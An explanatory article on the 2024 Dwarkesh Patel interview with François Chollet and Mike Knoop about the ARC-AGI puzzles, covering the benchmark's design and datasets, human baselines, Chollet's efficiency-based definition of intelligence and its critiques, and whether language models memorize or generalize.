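# The 2024 Dwarkesh Podcast debate over whether language models memorize or generalize

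## The interview and the puzzles it was about

On 11 June 2024 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published an interview with François Chollet, a Google researcher who created the neural-network software library Keras, and Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the automation company Zapier. Chollet and Knoop were launching a prize that day, worth a little over a million dollars, for a program that could solve the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). ARC is a collection of coloured-grid puzzles that Chollet released in 2019 as a kind of IQ test for machines. It is now called ARC-AGI-1 to distinguish it from its successors. People find most of the puzzles fairly easy, but GPT-4o, then OpenAI's newest language model, solved about one in twenty.

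Chollet and Patel disagreed about what that failure meant. Chollet held that language models store patterns during training and retrieve them later, that they cannot learn new skills efficiently, and that making them bigger won't change this. Patel pressed the view that larger models generalize more and that the missing parts would be fairly easy to add. The puzzles are no longer hard for machines. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) puts the best score on ARC-AGI-1 above 96% as of February 2026. That did not end the dispute, because Chollet had said in the interview that he would also want to know how a system got its score.

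### Who was arguing for what

Patel's episode, *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, runs for 93 minutes and 52 seconds. For the first hour, he and Chollet talk alone. They discuss ARC and why models do badly on it, the difference between skill and intelligence, whether a machine needs intelligence to take over most jobs, and what Chollet would build instead, a hybrid of neural networks and program search. Knoop then joins them. He had read Chollet's 2019 paper during the pandemic and later gave up an executive post at Zapier to do AI research. When he came back to ARC, he expected models to have beaten it as thoroughly as other tests, but the scores had barely moved in four years. The last half hour is about the prize and what would count as cheating at it.

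Patel called his part "socratic grilling" and said twice on air that he was playing devil's advocate, so his questions may not all reflect his own beliefs. He had recently interviewed several people who were bullish on language models and asked them why the models fail at ARC. He told Chollet that he found their explanations "somewhat contrived".

Speaking for himself, Patel said that models become better able to generalize as they get bigger, and that they do more than retrieve from memory. He thought models and people sit on one spectrum of generality, with models still at the early end, partly because they have far fewer parameters than a brain has synapses. He attributed other views to friends who expected AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine with the breadth of a human mind) within a couple of years, a timetable he did not adopt on air. These friends agreed with Chollet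 that scaling alone would not get there. They wanted to add slower, deliberate reasoning, more computation at the moment of answering, and reinforcement learning (training by reward, here for chains of reasoning that end in a correct answer), and they called all this relatively straightforward.

### What a language model is

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The function depends on the model's parameters, or weights, which are numbers, billions of them in a large model. The weights start out random. During training, a computer runs the model over text from books, websites and code, compares the predicted probabilities with the token that actually came next, and adjusts all the weights slightly to make that token more likely. After trillions of tokens,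 the model predicts well enough to write text. To generate text, a computer picks a likely token, appends it, and runs the model again.

Engineers call this long first stage pre-training. Fine-tuning continues this training on a smaller, chosen collection, such as questions paired with good answers, and it also changes the weights. Prompting gives the model new input without changing the weights, whether a user types a question or pastes in three solved problems and asks the model to solve a fourth. Models often do better with examples in the prompt, an effect researchers call in-context learning.

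Chollet told Patel that the main problem was the frozen weights, so in ordinary use the model "is not actually learning anything on the fly". Patel replied, in effect, that a big enough model might learn well from the prompt alone. ARC suits this argument because in each puzzle the solver sees a few examples and must then produce one more answer.

### An ARC task, worked through

Each task gives the solver a few example pairs of grids and usually one test grid. In every pair, the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to the test grid. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) reports an average of 3.3 example pairs per task, with grids of 1×1 to 30×30 cells and ten possible colours. The solver builds the answer from scratch, including choosing its size, and a single wrong cell fails the task. Chollet originally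 allowed three tries, with no feedback beyond right or wrong. The usual allowance is now two.

Here is an invented puzzle of the easier sort, with digits for colours and 0 for an empty cell.

```
Example 1                 Example 2

0 3 0      0 0 0          0 0 4      0 0 0
0 0 0  ->  0 0 0          1 0 0  ->  0 0 4
2 0 0      2 3 0          0 0 5      1 0 5


Test input

6 0 0 2
0 0 7 0
6 0 0 0
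0 0 0 8
```

Both pairs fit a rule in which each coloured cell drops straight down its column until it reaches the bottom row or lands on another cell. The first pair alone would also fit a rule that puts every coloured cell in the bottom row, but the second pair rules that out because the 4 comes to rest one row higher, on top of the 5. In the test grid, the two 6s pile up on the left, the 7 drops two rows, and the 2 lands on the 8.

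```
0 0 0 0
0 0 0 0
6 0 0 2
6 0 7 8
```

A program for the same rule takes a few lines of Python.

```python
def solve(grid):
    columns = zip(*grid)
    fallen = [sorted(column, key=bool) for column in columns]
    return [list(row) for row in zip(*fallen)]
```

The first line of the body turns rows into columns. The second sorts each column so that empty cells come first and coloured ones last, and since Python's sort never reorders ties, the coloured cells stay in their original order. The last line turns the columns back into rows. Chollet said in the interview that the solution to any ARC task is a very simple program like this once someone has written it down. The difficulty is finding it from two or three examples, and the falling program does not solve the next task, which has a different rule.

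Chollet designed the tasks to require very little prior knowledge, which he lists as core knowledge. A solver may need to know that objects hold together, persist when something covers them, and can touch and push each other. The list also includes quantities up to about ten and the ideas that shapes can have symmetries, rotate, or sit inside one another. Chollet thought one further item, the idea of a process heading for a goal, was useful but perhaps not strictly necessary. No task involves language or pictures of real things. Chollet made most of the tasks by hand because he reasoned that if one program had generated them all, a competitor could solve them by reverse-engineering that program.

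Patel doubted that the list contained only core knowledge. A line that bounces off a wall reminded him of Pong, and he suspected that people pick up such patterns from screens as they grow up. Chollet answered that bouncing is core knowledge too, and that children acquire core knowledge mostly from experience in their first three or four years. He was more cautious in his 2019 paper, where he wrote that the nature of innate human knowledge is an open problem and that ARC may not capture it correctly.

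A second complaint concerned the format. A person sees coloured shapes, while a language model usually receives the puzzle as text, with each row written as digits inside brackets. Patel said that people would struggle with that too, and that models trained on images from the start might do much better. Chollet replied that the grids are small and easy to write out as a sequence, and that a model fine-tuned on some ARC tasks copes well with small variations of them, so reading the grid can't be the obstacle. He cited no published experiment for this. Patel offered a small piece of evidence for Chollet's side, from a single attempt at one puzzle given as an image. At dinner a few nights earlier, he had shown the puzzle to friends who do machine-learning research. They were sure a language model could solve it, but when they gave ChatGPT a screenshot, it missed the pattern.

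### Four sets of puzzles

ARC-AGI-1 began with 1,000 tasks, of which Chollet published 800. By the end of 2024, when *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reported on the contest, the tasks fell into four sets.

| Set | Tasks | Who has access | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public training | 400 | anyone | practice; the easiest set |
| Public evaluation | 400 | anyone | open comparison of systems |
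| Semi-private | 100 | the organisers, and model providers during a test | testing commercial models |
| Private | 100 | a few trusted parties | scoring the contest |

The two hidden sets exist because language models may have trained on the public tasks. The 800 public tasks are in plain files on GitHub, the main site where programmers share code, and developers train language models on text from GitHub. Past contestants have also posted solution programs there. If a model solves a public task, nobody outside the company that built it can be sure whether it found the rule or had the answer in its training data.

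Puzzles used to test a commercial model cannot be kept fully secret, since testing GPT-4o, for example, means sending them to OpenAI's computers. The organisers therefore added a semi-private set just after the interview. ARC Prize, the body that Knoop and Chollet set up to run the contest, asks providers to agree not to keep the data. It also monitors the gap between a model's public and semi-private scores for signs that the hidden tasks have leaked.

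That gap is hard to interpret. In ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard*, GPT-4o drops from 9% on the public evaluation set to 5% on the semi-private one, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet drops from 21% to 14%. Leakage could explain those drops, but not the larger one, from 39% to 17%, for the winning program from the 2020 contest. Its author built it by hand without a language model, so it cannot have been trained on anything from GitHub. Either the author had tuned it to the public tasks or the semi-private ones are harder. A system by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, uses GPT-4o to write many candidate programs, and it scored 42% on the public set and 43% on the semi-private one. ARC Prize concluded that its evaluation sets were not equally difficult, although it had intended them to be, and that it did not know why. It is therefore risky to compare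 scores from different sets, as much commentary on ARC does.

The private set also has weaknesses. It has not changed since 2019, and by December 2024 contestants had made about 10,000 submissions against it, and each score revealed a little about the tasks. ARC Prize also found that teams in the 2020 contest had, between them, solved 49% of the set's tasks, all using some form of brute-force program search.

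### The prize and the scores to beat

ARC Prize (2024) wrote in its launch announcement that "AGI progress has stalled". The organisers said this was because laboratories had stopped publishing their methods and language models had drawn researchers away from everything else. They designed the rules to counter both trends. A team had to reach 85% on the private set to win the grand prize, which Knoop gave as $500,000 in the interview. (Vahdati and colleagues give $600,000 for the 2024 contest; Knoop had said on air that the prize would go up if ARC was still unsolved after the first few months.) Another $100,000 would be awarded that year even if no team reached 85%, half for top scores and half for the best paper explaining one. To collect any of the money, a team had to put its solution into the public domain. Knoop expected the contest to take years.

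Each entry ran on one Nvidia P100, an ageing graphics processor, for at most 12 hours, or about seven minutes for each of the 100 tasks. Entries had no internet access, which ruled out GPT-4o, Claude and every other model that runs only on its owner's servers, though contestants could use an openly downloadable model small enough to fit. This exclusion was the most common complaint on the first day. ARC Prize (2024) replied in an update that it banned internet access to prevent cheating and limited computing mainly for the sake of efficiency. With unlimited computing, it said, someone could search blindly through programs until one fitted, which is not how people reason. The computing limit follows from Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills.

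It also meant that the contest could not test whether the largest models could solve the puzzles, which was what Patel most wanted to know. When he said so, Chollet agreed that the question was interesting and wanted a separate track for it. The public leaderboard, with scores checked on a semi-private set of puzzles, followed within weeks.

*Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, Palmarini and Moskvichev, 2023) reports that the 2020 winner solved 21% of the hidden tasks, and that a combination of the top two entries solved 31%. By June 2024 the record was only a little higher. Patel credited Jack Cole with 35%, though the launch announcement gives the top score as 34%. Cole's model had 240 million parameters, which Patel estimated was about a thousandth of the size of the leading commercial models, and it kept adjusting its weights to the examples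 in each new puzzle. GPT-4o, with ordinary prompting, scored 5%. Cole's and GPT-4o's scores come from different hidden sets, but uneven difficulty is unlikely to explain all of a sevenfold difference. To Patel, 35% from so small a model suggested that models would soon do well on ARC, as they had on other benchmarks. Chollet attributed the score to the weight adjustments, and said the same model would get one or two per cent without them.

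### How well people do

Chollet's argument depends on the puzzles being easy for people. In the interview, he said that any smart person should get 90 to 95%, and that a five-year-old "could definitely do over 50%". Patel guessed that average people would be mediocre, but Chollet answered that they had tried it and average people scored about 85%. Patel asked whether those people were workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online jobs for pay. He doubted that such workers represent the median human, and later said he would like to see someone replicate the figure, since results from small samples often fail to hold up.

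Chollet named no study, but the number is close to the 83.8% reported in *Fast and flexible* (Johnson, Vong and colleagues, 2021). The researchers gave 95 Mechanical Turk workers ten tasks each, with three attempts per task. The tasks came from a pool of 40, drawn from the training set after the researchers had removed every task with more than one test grid or an answer larger than 15×15. The 2020 contest winner, the program that solved 21% of the hidden tasks, solved 57.5% of these 40. Its author had the training tasks to practise on, which explains some of the difference, but the 40 tasks were probably also easier.

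ARC Prize conceded the main point within a day. It said in an update that it had wrongly equated the 85% target with average human performance on the public evaluation set, when the published tests had used only the easier training set. It kept the target, which it called "somewhat arbitrary", and maintained that humans can solve every task, since people had checked them all by hand.

Patel got the replication he wanted in September with *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024), a study of 1,729 Mechanical Turk workers that covered all 800 public tasks. Most participants received five random tasks from one of the two sets, so that ten to twelve people attempted each task. Individual puzzles had no time limit.

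| Average share of tasks solved | Training set | Public evaluation set |
|---|---|---|
| Within one attempt | 59.9% | 47.8% |
| Within two attempts | 72.6% | 60.2% |
| Within three attempts | 76.2% | 64.2% |
| Range for three attempts, allowing for dropouts | 73.3–77.2% | 55.9–68.9% |

The ranges are there because many people quit, including 242 of the 946 on the evaluation set. LeGris and colleagues filled in the missing answers first as all wrong and then as all right, and they regard both extremes as unrealistic. (Vahdati and colleagues credit this study with 77% on the public evaluation set. That matches the top of its range for the training set.)

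Patel was right to distrust the 85% figure. On the harder public set, with the two attempts that systems now get, the average worker solves about 60%, well below the grand-prize target. Nobody in this study attempted the hidden sets, which may be harder still. The study gives more support to the claim that mattered more to Chollet's argument. Of the 800 tasks, 790 were each solved by at least one person, although only about ten people tried each task. On the harder public set, even the pessimistic estimate for people is several times GPT-4o's 9%. The workers also received a flat $10, with a possible $1 bonus for one correct and adequately explained answer, and LeGris and colleagues warn against reading the averages as a measure of what people can do when they try. Chollet offered no data for his remark about five-year-olds.

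On the evaluation set, a third of the workers solved every task they tried, and one in six solved none. This spread looks something like the human spectrum Patel had in mind, but it is weak evidence because each worker tried only about five puzzles and there is no way to tell whether those who failed were confused or bored.

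## Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet's case against language models rests on the definition of intelligence in his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. The paper defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, taking into account what it already knew, how much practice it had, and how far the tasks went beyond that practice. By this definition, a child losing her first chess game may be far more intelligent than a program that beats every human. ARC Prize uses a shorter version, which defines AGI as a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans.

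### Why skill does not show intelligence

Chollet uses "skill" to mean how well a system performs a task, regardless of how it came to do so. Developers can give a system skill by writing the solution into it in advance, or by giving it so much practice that little on the test is new to it. Either way, the score reflects the developers' effort more than the system's ability to learn.

Chollet's example of the first kind was insects. He told Patel that many of them run on genetically wired behavioural programs, so that a given stimulus produces a suitable response. They get through life very well without needing to learn anything, and he would not call them intelligent. His example of the second kind was ARC. A team could make hundreds of thousands of puzzles by hand, then have a computer generate variations until there were hundreds of millions. Some would overlap with the hidden test, and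 a model trained on them could score very highly without working out anything new.

The distinction also determines how he reads the main evidence for the scaling view. Researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between the computation used to train a model and its performance. Chollet said that "performance" here meant benchmark scores, mostly on tests where stored knowledge or a stored method is enough. Bigger models therefore become more skilful and useful but, in his view, not more intelligent. He agreed with Patel that bigger models seem to pick up more general ways of reasoning, but he didn't consider this intelligence. He argued that adding skills one after another never produces the ability to master a skill that isn't among them.

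### Local, broad and extreme generalization

Chollet does not treat generalization as something a system either has or lacks. His 2019 paper describes several degrees of it.

Local generalization means handling new cases of a known task. For example, a program trained on labelled photographs of cats and dogs can sort photographs it has never seen, but its programmers knew what sort of picture to expect.

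Broad generalization means handling situations within a domain that the designers did not foresee. The paper's example is a household robot that can walk into a stranger's kitchen and make a cup of coffee. The kitchen might have an unfamiliar coffee machine, a stuck drawer or a cat on the worktop, and nobody could list every such possibility in advance.

Extreme generalization means handling tasks that share only abstract features with anything encountered before. In 2019, Chollet's only examples were people and perhaps some other animals. Ordinary people can learn to fly an aeroplane or do calculus, though no human ancestor on the savannah did either.

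The boundaries between kinds of generalization are not sharp. *Knowledge transfer between simple discrete worlds* (2026) builds its tests from combinations of rules and makes them harder by withholding more rules, or different ones, from training. It classifies its three easier levels as local generalization and its hardest as only a small step towards broad generalization.

Chollet also distinguishes situations that are new to a system from those that are new to its developers. If a programmer foresaw a type of chess position and wrote a rule for it, the program does not have to adapt when it first encounters such a position. He therefore wants tests that are new to both the system and its developers, which is another reason to keep some ARC tasks hidden.

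### The formula

The paper turns the definition into a formula that scores a system on each task and averages the scores.

```
               value × skill × generalization difficulty
task score  =  -----------------------------------------
                         priors + experience

intelligence  =  average task score over the scope
```

The scope is the set of tasks under consideration. The formula scores intelligence only over a given scope, not in general. For human-like intelligence, the scope would be the tasks people can learn. Value is a weight the evaluator gives each task to reflect how much it matters and to put skills measured in different units on a common scale. Skill is the level the system has to reach, such as 90% correct.

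The remaining terms are amounts of information, which Chollet measures by algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. A million zeros have low complexity because a very short program can print them, but the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity because no program much shorter than the list can print them. A solution to a task is also a program, and Chollet uses the length of the shortest one that reaches the required skill as the unit for the other terms.

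- **Priors** are the share of that solution the system already has when it starts. If the solution takes 1,000 bits to write down from scratch, and only 800 given everything in the system's starting state, the priors are 0.2.
- **Experience** is the relevant information in the practice material, added up step by step. Each step counts what the new data could add to what the system has at that moment. Irrelevant data count for nothing, and so does anything the system has already absorbed. If it failed to absorb something, that information counts again the next time it comes round.
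- **Generalization difficulty** is the share of the solution that neither the practice nor the starting state supplies. To find it, one takes the shortest program that does as well as possible on the practice cases and asks how much more it would take to write the full solution. If the practice program already solves the test, the difficulty is zero.

A system might learn the same task from many different courses of practice, so the formula averages over them, giving more weight to the more likely ones.

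Chollet's formula covers only information, though he mentions computing, time and energy as other kinds of efficiency that one could measure. The contest's limit on computing extends the idea of efficiency beyond information, as does ARC-AGI-3, a later benchmark of small interactive games that also counts how many actions a system needs.

### The same score after different amounts of practice

In a hypothetical example, three systems all play a new card game correctly 90% of the time. The shortest program that plays this well is 1,000 bits long, and the task has a value of 1.

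Systems A and B each start with 200 useful bits. They practise on the same ten sample games, which supply another 400. The last 400 bits concern situations that never arise in those games, so the generalization difficulty is 0.4 for both.

System A absorbs everything in one pass through the games, so its experience is 0.4. System B absorbs only 8 bits per pass and needs fifty passes. On the first pass, the games contain 400 bits it lacks, on the second 392, on the third 384, and so on down to 8. These add up to 10,200 bits, so its experience is 10.2. System C has no practice because its programmers wrote the whole solution into it.

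| System | Skill | Generalization difficulty | Priors | Experience | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 10.2 | 0.035 |
| C | 0.9 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

A, B and C would tie on an ordinary leaderboard. Under Chollet's formula, A scores about seventeen times as high as B, and C scores zero because it never had to go beyond what its programmers gave it.

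### What ARC can and cannot control

ARC reports the share of tasks solved, and nobody computes this formula for it. Chollet tried to design the tasks so that the formula's other terms would be roughly equal for everyone.

| Term | What ARC fixes | What outsiders don't know about a model with secret training data |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | grid puzzles only | – |
| Value | every task counts the same | – |
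| Skill | exact answers only | – |
| Generalization difficulty | hidden tasks, each meant to need a new rule | how closely puzzles in its training data resemble the hidden ones |
| Priors | tasks need only core knowledge | what else it brings to the puzzle |
| Experience | a few example pairs per task | how many similar puzzles it practised on |

ARC can limit the prior knowledge its puzzles require, but it can't control how much a solver has already learned. A child and a language model see the same three example pairs, though the model may have trained on a vast number of similar puzzles first. Chollet told Patel that Jack Cole's entry had trained on millions of generated ARC-like tasks. Outsiders can't tell how much the big commercial models have trained on similar puzzles, because the laboratories don't disclose such details.

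This makes a low ARC score easier to interpret than a high one. If a model has read much of the internet and can read the grids, but still fails at puzzles that need only a young child's knowledge, it is probably not using what it knows very efficiently. If it succeeds, it may have learned efficiently or practised a great deal. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) argues that benchmarks in general show that a model has reached some level of behaviour, but not how it got there. A low score doesn't show why a model failed either, so it should also be interpreted with caution.

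This is why Chollet cared how a system got its score. When Patel asked whether a model that reached 80% on ARC would put the field on track for AGI, Chollet said "Quite possibly, yes", but added that he would want the model not to have trained on material that tried to anticipate the test. Patel objected that ARC was supposed to be impossible to anticipate. Chollet agreed that this would be true of a perfect benchmark, but said ARC was not perfect.

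### Why a model that has seen everything would need to generalize

Patel wasn't sure that this should matter. He said that models get to see everything, and a task that is new to a person may be routine for them. He asked why people shouldn't use that advantage instead of insisting on tasks unlike the models' training data.

Chollet replied that nobody can train a model on everything it might encounter, because the space of possible tasks is infinite and the world changes every day. Even training on millions of tasks, he said, covers "zero percent" of that space.

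The point about infinity is weak on its own. An addition program can do infinitely many sums, almost none of which anyone has tried on it. A model does not need to have seen a task if it has seen others close enough, so the argument depends on how often life produces tasks that are not close to anything in the training data.

Chollet's argument from a changing world is stronger, and he supported it with evolution. In a stable and predictable environment, he said, evolution would have found the best behaviour and written it into human genes, as it did for insects. People are instead born knowing very little but able to learn very efficiently. That fits his account, but people may learn for another reason. A human genome holds less than a gigabyte of data, far too little to specify each of the brain's trillions of connections. A large brain would have to learn much of its wiring even in a world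 that never changed, so the fact that people learn does not show how much novelty they face.

After Chollet described how a team could brute-force ARC by generating puzzles, Patel asked what good intelligence was if that approach worked for everything that supposedly requires it.

Chollet answered with a comparison to strategy games in which players move across a map partly covered by fog. They know nothing about some areas and know others only as they were when they last looked. He asked Patel to replace the map with all the situations a person might get into and the ways one leads to another. Intelligence is then a pathfinding algorithm that, given a goal, finds a good route with incomplete and partly outdated information. With a complete and current map, a player could memorize the best route between every pair of points and never search again. No such map exists for life because nobody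 can list its future situations beforehand.

This argument is clearer than the one about infinity, and it leaves a large role for memory, which is enough when every situation is known in advance. Chollet said that a system can reach any level of skill without intelligence if someone can describe the problem and its solution precisely enough, and he accepted that this might cover many jobs. He and Patel disagreed here about how much can't be known in advance, and neither had a measurement.

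Chollet told Patel that every hour of a person's day contains more novelty than any language model could handle. His example was that Patel had never been in that room or interviewed him before. But a new room resembles other rooms, and a podcaster's next interview resembles earlier ones. On Chollet's own scale, much of this looks like local generalization, which he agrees language models can do. An engineer facing an unprecedented kind of failure would have been a better example.

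A company could also restore its model's skill by retraining it whenever the world changes, but Chollet would say the company's engineers had done the adapting. He said he would change his mind about language models if he saw a "critical mass" of cases in which a model adapted on the spot to a task that was truly new relative to its training data.

### Objections to the definition

Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, accepts that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence but doubts that everything people mean by the word reduces to it. He notes that others have asked whether Chollet's definition covers creativity. He also raised the definition with Leslie Valiant, a computer scientist who has his own theory of how people learn. Valiant replied that Chollet certainly had a model, and asked what real-world phenomenon it corresponded to.

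Chollet gave Patel something like an answer when he quoted a line he attributed to the psychologist Jean Piaget, that "intelligence is what you use when you don't know what to do". The line doesn't show that the everyday word "intelligence" means only the ability to cope with the unfamiliar, but Chollet's argument about language models doesn't depend on that definition. If the models cope badly with unfamiliar tasks, that matters even if someone prefers to call their skills intelligence.

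*On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) objects that measuring intelligence by learning efficiency presupposes a constant rate of learning. Chollet's formula doesn't require one, since it adds up all the experience a system needs to reach a given skill level, however unevenly it learns. But the total doesn't show how the rate of learning varied along the way. If one learner reaches 60% faster but another reaches 95% faster, their ranking depends on which level the evaluator picks.

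The same work calls Chollet's approach somewhat anthropocentric. This was deliberate, as Chollet wrote in 2019 that tests should measure a specifically human-like form of intelligence and compare machines with people. However, *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence in humans and machines* (2022) adopts his definition to avoid anthropocentrism, and the formula doesn't mention language, tools or any other human speciality. The definition becomes anthropocentric when someone chooses the scope and which priors to allow, as Chollet did for ARC.

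#### The mathematics

Gurevich criticizes Chollet's formula for generalization difficulty more than the idea behind it. The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. Theorists usually ignore this because switching languages changes the length by at most a fixed amount, regardless of the program. But generalization difficulty is a ratio of two lengths, and adding the same amount to both can change the ratio greatly. Gurevich supposes that the lengths are 1 and 100 in one language, which gives a difficulty of 0.01, nearly the easiest possible. In another language, both lengths are a million higher, so the same task has a difficulty of 1,000,001 divided by 1,000,100, which is almost exactly 1 and nearly the hardest possible.

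_What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?_ (2025) makes a related criticism of both Chollet's measure and an older one by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, which scores an agent by how well it achieves goals across many environments. The paper argues that both are highly subjective because they treat intelligence as a property of software, and what software does depends on the machine that interprets it.

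An evaluator could settle on one language with as little built-in information as possible, which Gurevich grants would work in principle. But no program can compute these shortest lengths in general, or even approximate them to within a fixed error. Gurevich concludes that the formalism matters little to Chollet's approach and can serve as inspiration, which seems right. The formula helps show what a fair comparison has to take into account, but the card-game example had precise scores only because its numbers were made up.

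#### Evolution as training

Patel said several times that people have had training too. Their ancestors spent billions of years learning about space and objects, he said, while models were only beginning to train on images. If those years count as training, a child who solves a puzzle from three examples isn't an efficient learner.

The definition counts whatever evolution left in a newborn brain as priors, and the formula accounts for what a system starts with, not how long evolution took to produce it. In his paper, Chollet divides what people are born with into equipment for sensing and moving, ways of learning, and knowledge about the world. He thinks a fair test has to match that innate knowledge, so he built ARC around core knowledge. He added in the interview that each day differs in important ways from any day a person's ancestors lived, so evolution can't have supplied the answers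 in advance.

This is a decent reply, but it leaves open which starting point to use for a language model, and the formula works with any. If the starting point is before pre-training, the trillions of training tokens count as experience, which can grow without limit, as it did for system B. If it is the end of pre-training, everything in the weights counts as priors. Priors can't exceed 1, because a system can't start with more than the whole solution, and the only experience left is the few examples in the prompt. A model that solved new puzzles would score far better under the second choice. Chollet compares untrained models with newborn people, while in Patel's argument pre-training corresponds to evolution and childhood together. Under either choice, a model gets no credit for a puzzle whose solution it had already stored.

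#### One kind of puzzle

Finally, ARC scores might reflect skill at ARC puzzles rather than a general ability to learn. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) compares rival definitions of AGI and calls this the sharpest criticism of Chollet's. His definition covers learning of any kind, but ARC tests only whether a system can infer rules from coloured grids. ARC's defenders answer that the puzzles are deliberately varied and easy for people, so a system that fails them has a real gap in its abilities.

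That answer is reasonable, but it only covers systems that fail the puzzles. A system that solves them might still be poor at learning everything else. Psychologists have found that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on quite different ones, as Gurevich notes. Nobody can assume the same of a machine, especially if its developers have been working on the kind of puzzle it solves.

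Chollet told Patel that even a system that solved ARC from core knowledge alone would probably not be AGI. He would still regard it as a huge milestone, because the system could work out a program from two or three examples. He also admitted that some ARC tasks resemble each other, and that some may resemble things already online.

Patel accepted more of the definition than his questions suggest. Towards the end of his hour alone with Chollet, he said he wasn't denying that generalization is the basis of intelligence. They disagreed about how much language models already generalize.

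## The central disagreement: retrieving stored programs or generalizing

Chollet accepted that language models generalize to some extent. He told Patel that they store methods as well as facts, and that they can apply a stored method to input they have never seen. But he claimed that they do little else, so they fail when no stored method fits. Patel thought that models also did more than retrieve stored methods, and that bigger models went further beyond retrieval.

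### A database of small programs

The account comes from Chollet's October 2023 essay *How I think about LLM prompt engineering*. He starts with word2vec, a much simpler system that Google researchers built in 2013. Word2vec turns each word into a vector, a list of numbers that one can picture as a position in space, and places words that often occur together close to each other. The researchers noticed that if they took the vector for "king", subtracted "man" and added "woman", they landed near "queen". The same shift turned other male nouns into female ones, although nobody had trained the system to do this. In effect, the shift is a tiny program that takes a word and outputs its female counterpart.

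Chollet sees a language model as similar to word2vec but vastly larger. Both represent tokens as vectors, but a language model passes them through dozens of layers, each recombining the vectors from the previous one. With billions of weights, it can hold transformations far more complicated than a single shift, such as one that rewrites a poem in the style of Shakespeare. Chollet calls these transformations vector programs and says that a model contains millions of them, which form as a by-product of training it to predict text.

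A prompt both selects a program and supplies its input. If someone asks a model to rewrite a poem in the style of Shakespeare, the words "rewrite in the style of" select the program, and "Shakespeare" and the poem are its inputs.

Unlike an ordinary database, which holds separate entries, the model stores its programs in a continuous space where neighbouring points are slightly different programs. Changing "rewrite" to "rephrase" in a prompt retrieves a neighbouring program, which may work better or worse. The space also has points between the stored programs, so people can get more out of a model than its training put in, though some of it will be wrong. Chollet takes the sensitivity to wording as a sign that the model doesn't understand the request, since both words ask for the same thing. This is weak evidence, because rewording a question changes people's answers too.

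In the essay, Chollet called this "only a mental model" and advised readers to keep others in mind. He was less tentative in the interview, saying it was "pretty obvious" that models don't build new programs on the fly. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (December 2024), he summarized the account as "memorize, fetch, apply", but thought it did not fit OpenAI's newest reasoning models.

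The account explains why school maths didn't impress Chollet. Patel said that models scored 95% on GSM8K, a set of word problems, and argued that solving them takes reasoning. Chollet replied that this depends on the definition of reasoning. A solver may recognize the type of problem, put the new numbers into a method it already has, and work out the answer. He didn't mind if people called that reasoning. But a solver that has no method must build one from parts of others. He said this was "dramatically harder" and thought models were very bad at it.

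### Why a curve might generalize only locally

A model trains on far more text than its fixed number of weights could store word for word, so it has to compress. Chollet said that a model learning a new program tries to express it using pieces of programs it already has, and he agreed with Patel that this is real generalization. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) provides some experimental support for the idea of reusable pieces. Researchers first trained models on the output of simple algorithms, then found structures inside them that helped when the models later trained on algorithmic reasoning and on language.

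Patel asked why compression should stop short of general intelligence if it takes a model from single cases to a skill, and then to what several skills have in common. Chollet answered that the model is "a big parametric curve", and that a curve can only generalize locally.

Training adjusts the weights by gradient descent, which requires the model's error to vary smoothly as the weights change. The result is a smooth function fitted to the training data. A tide curve illustrates Chollet's worry on a small scale. If someone measures the tide every hour for two days and fits a flexible curve through the points, the curve will give a good estimate for half past three on the first afternoon. It may give nonsense for the following week, because it was not fitted to any measurements from that period. A short formula with a cycle of about twelve and a half hours would do fairly well on both.

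This picture becomes unclear when each data point consists of thousands of numbers. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, defined interpolation as falling inside the convex hull of the training data, the shape a tightly stretched skin would make around all the points. They argued from theory and experiments that with more than a hundred dimensions, a new sample almost never falls inside. There are so many directions that it nearly always sticks out in at least one. If they are right, neural networks that work well are almost always extrapolating, and calling them interpolators doesn't explain how they work.

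Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, disagreed after looking at the last layer before a network's output. In that layer, the vectors for most test samples fell inside the hull of the training vectors. Closeness to the training data also tracked accuracy better than being inside the hull did. This supports Chollet's view that networks do best near what they have seen, but it means "near" depends on how the network represents things. Two puzzles that look nothing alike can be neighbours if the network represents them by the rule they share.

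*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (Li and Webb, 2026) reports a relevant experiment. The researchers trained networks from scratch on triples of arbitrary tokens that follow either an ABA or an ABB pattern. With everyday words as tokens, a prompt might be "lamp fork lamp" followed by "river chair", and the network should answer "river". In some runs, every token appeared only as an A or only as a B during training, and the researchers swapped these roles for the test. A network that had learned which tokens go where would answer wrongly, while one that had learned the patterns would still be right. The networks failed the swapped test with a vocabulary of only 100 tokens and two rules, but passed with larger vocabularies.

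Multilayer perceptrons behaved the same way. These are the simplest kind of neural network, without the attention mechanism that language models use to relate one token to another, and they are a clear example of a smooth fitted curve. So a network can be a fitted curve and still learn a rule that holds even where token associations in its data conflict with it.

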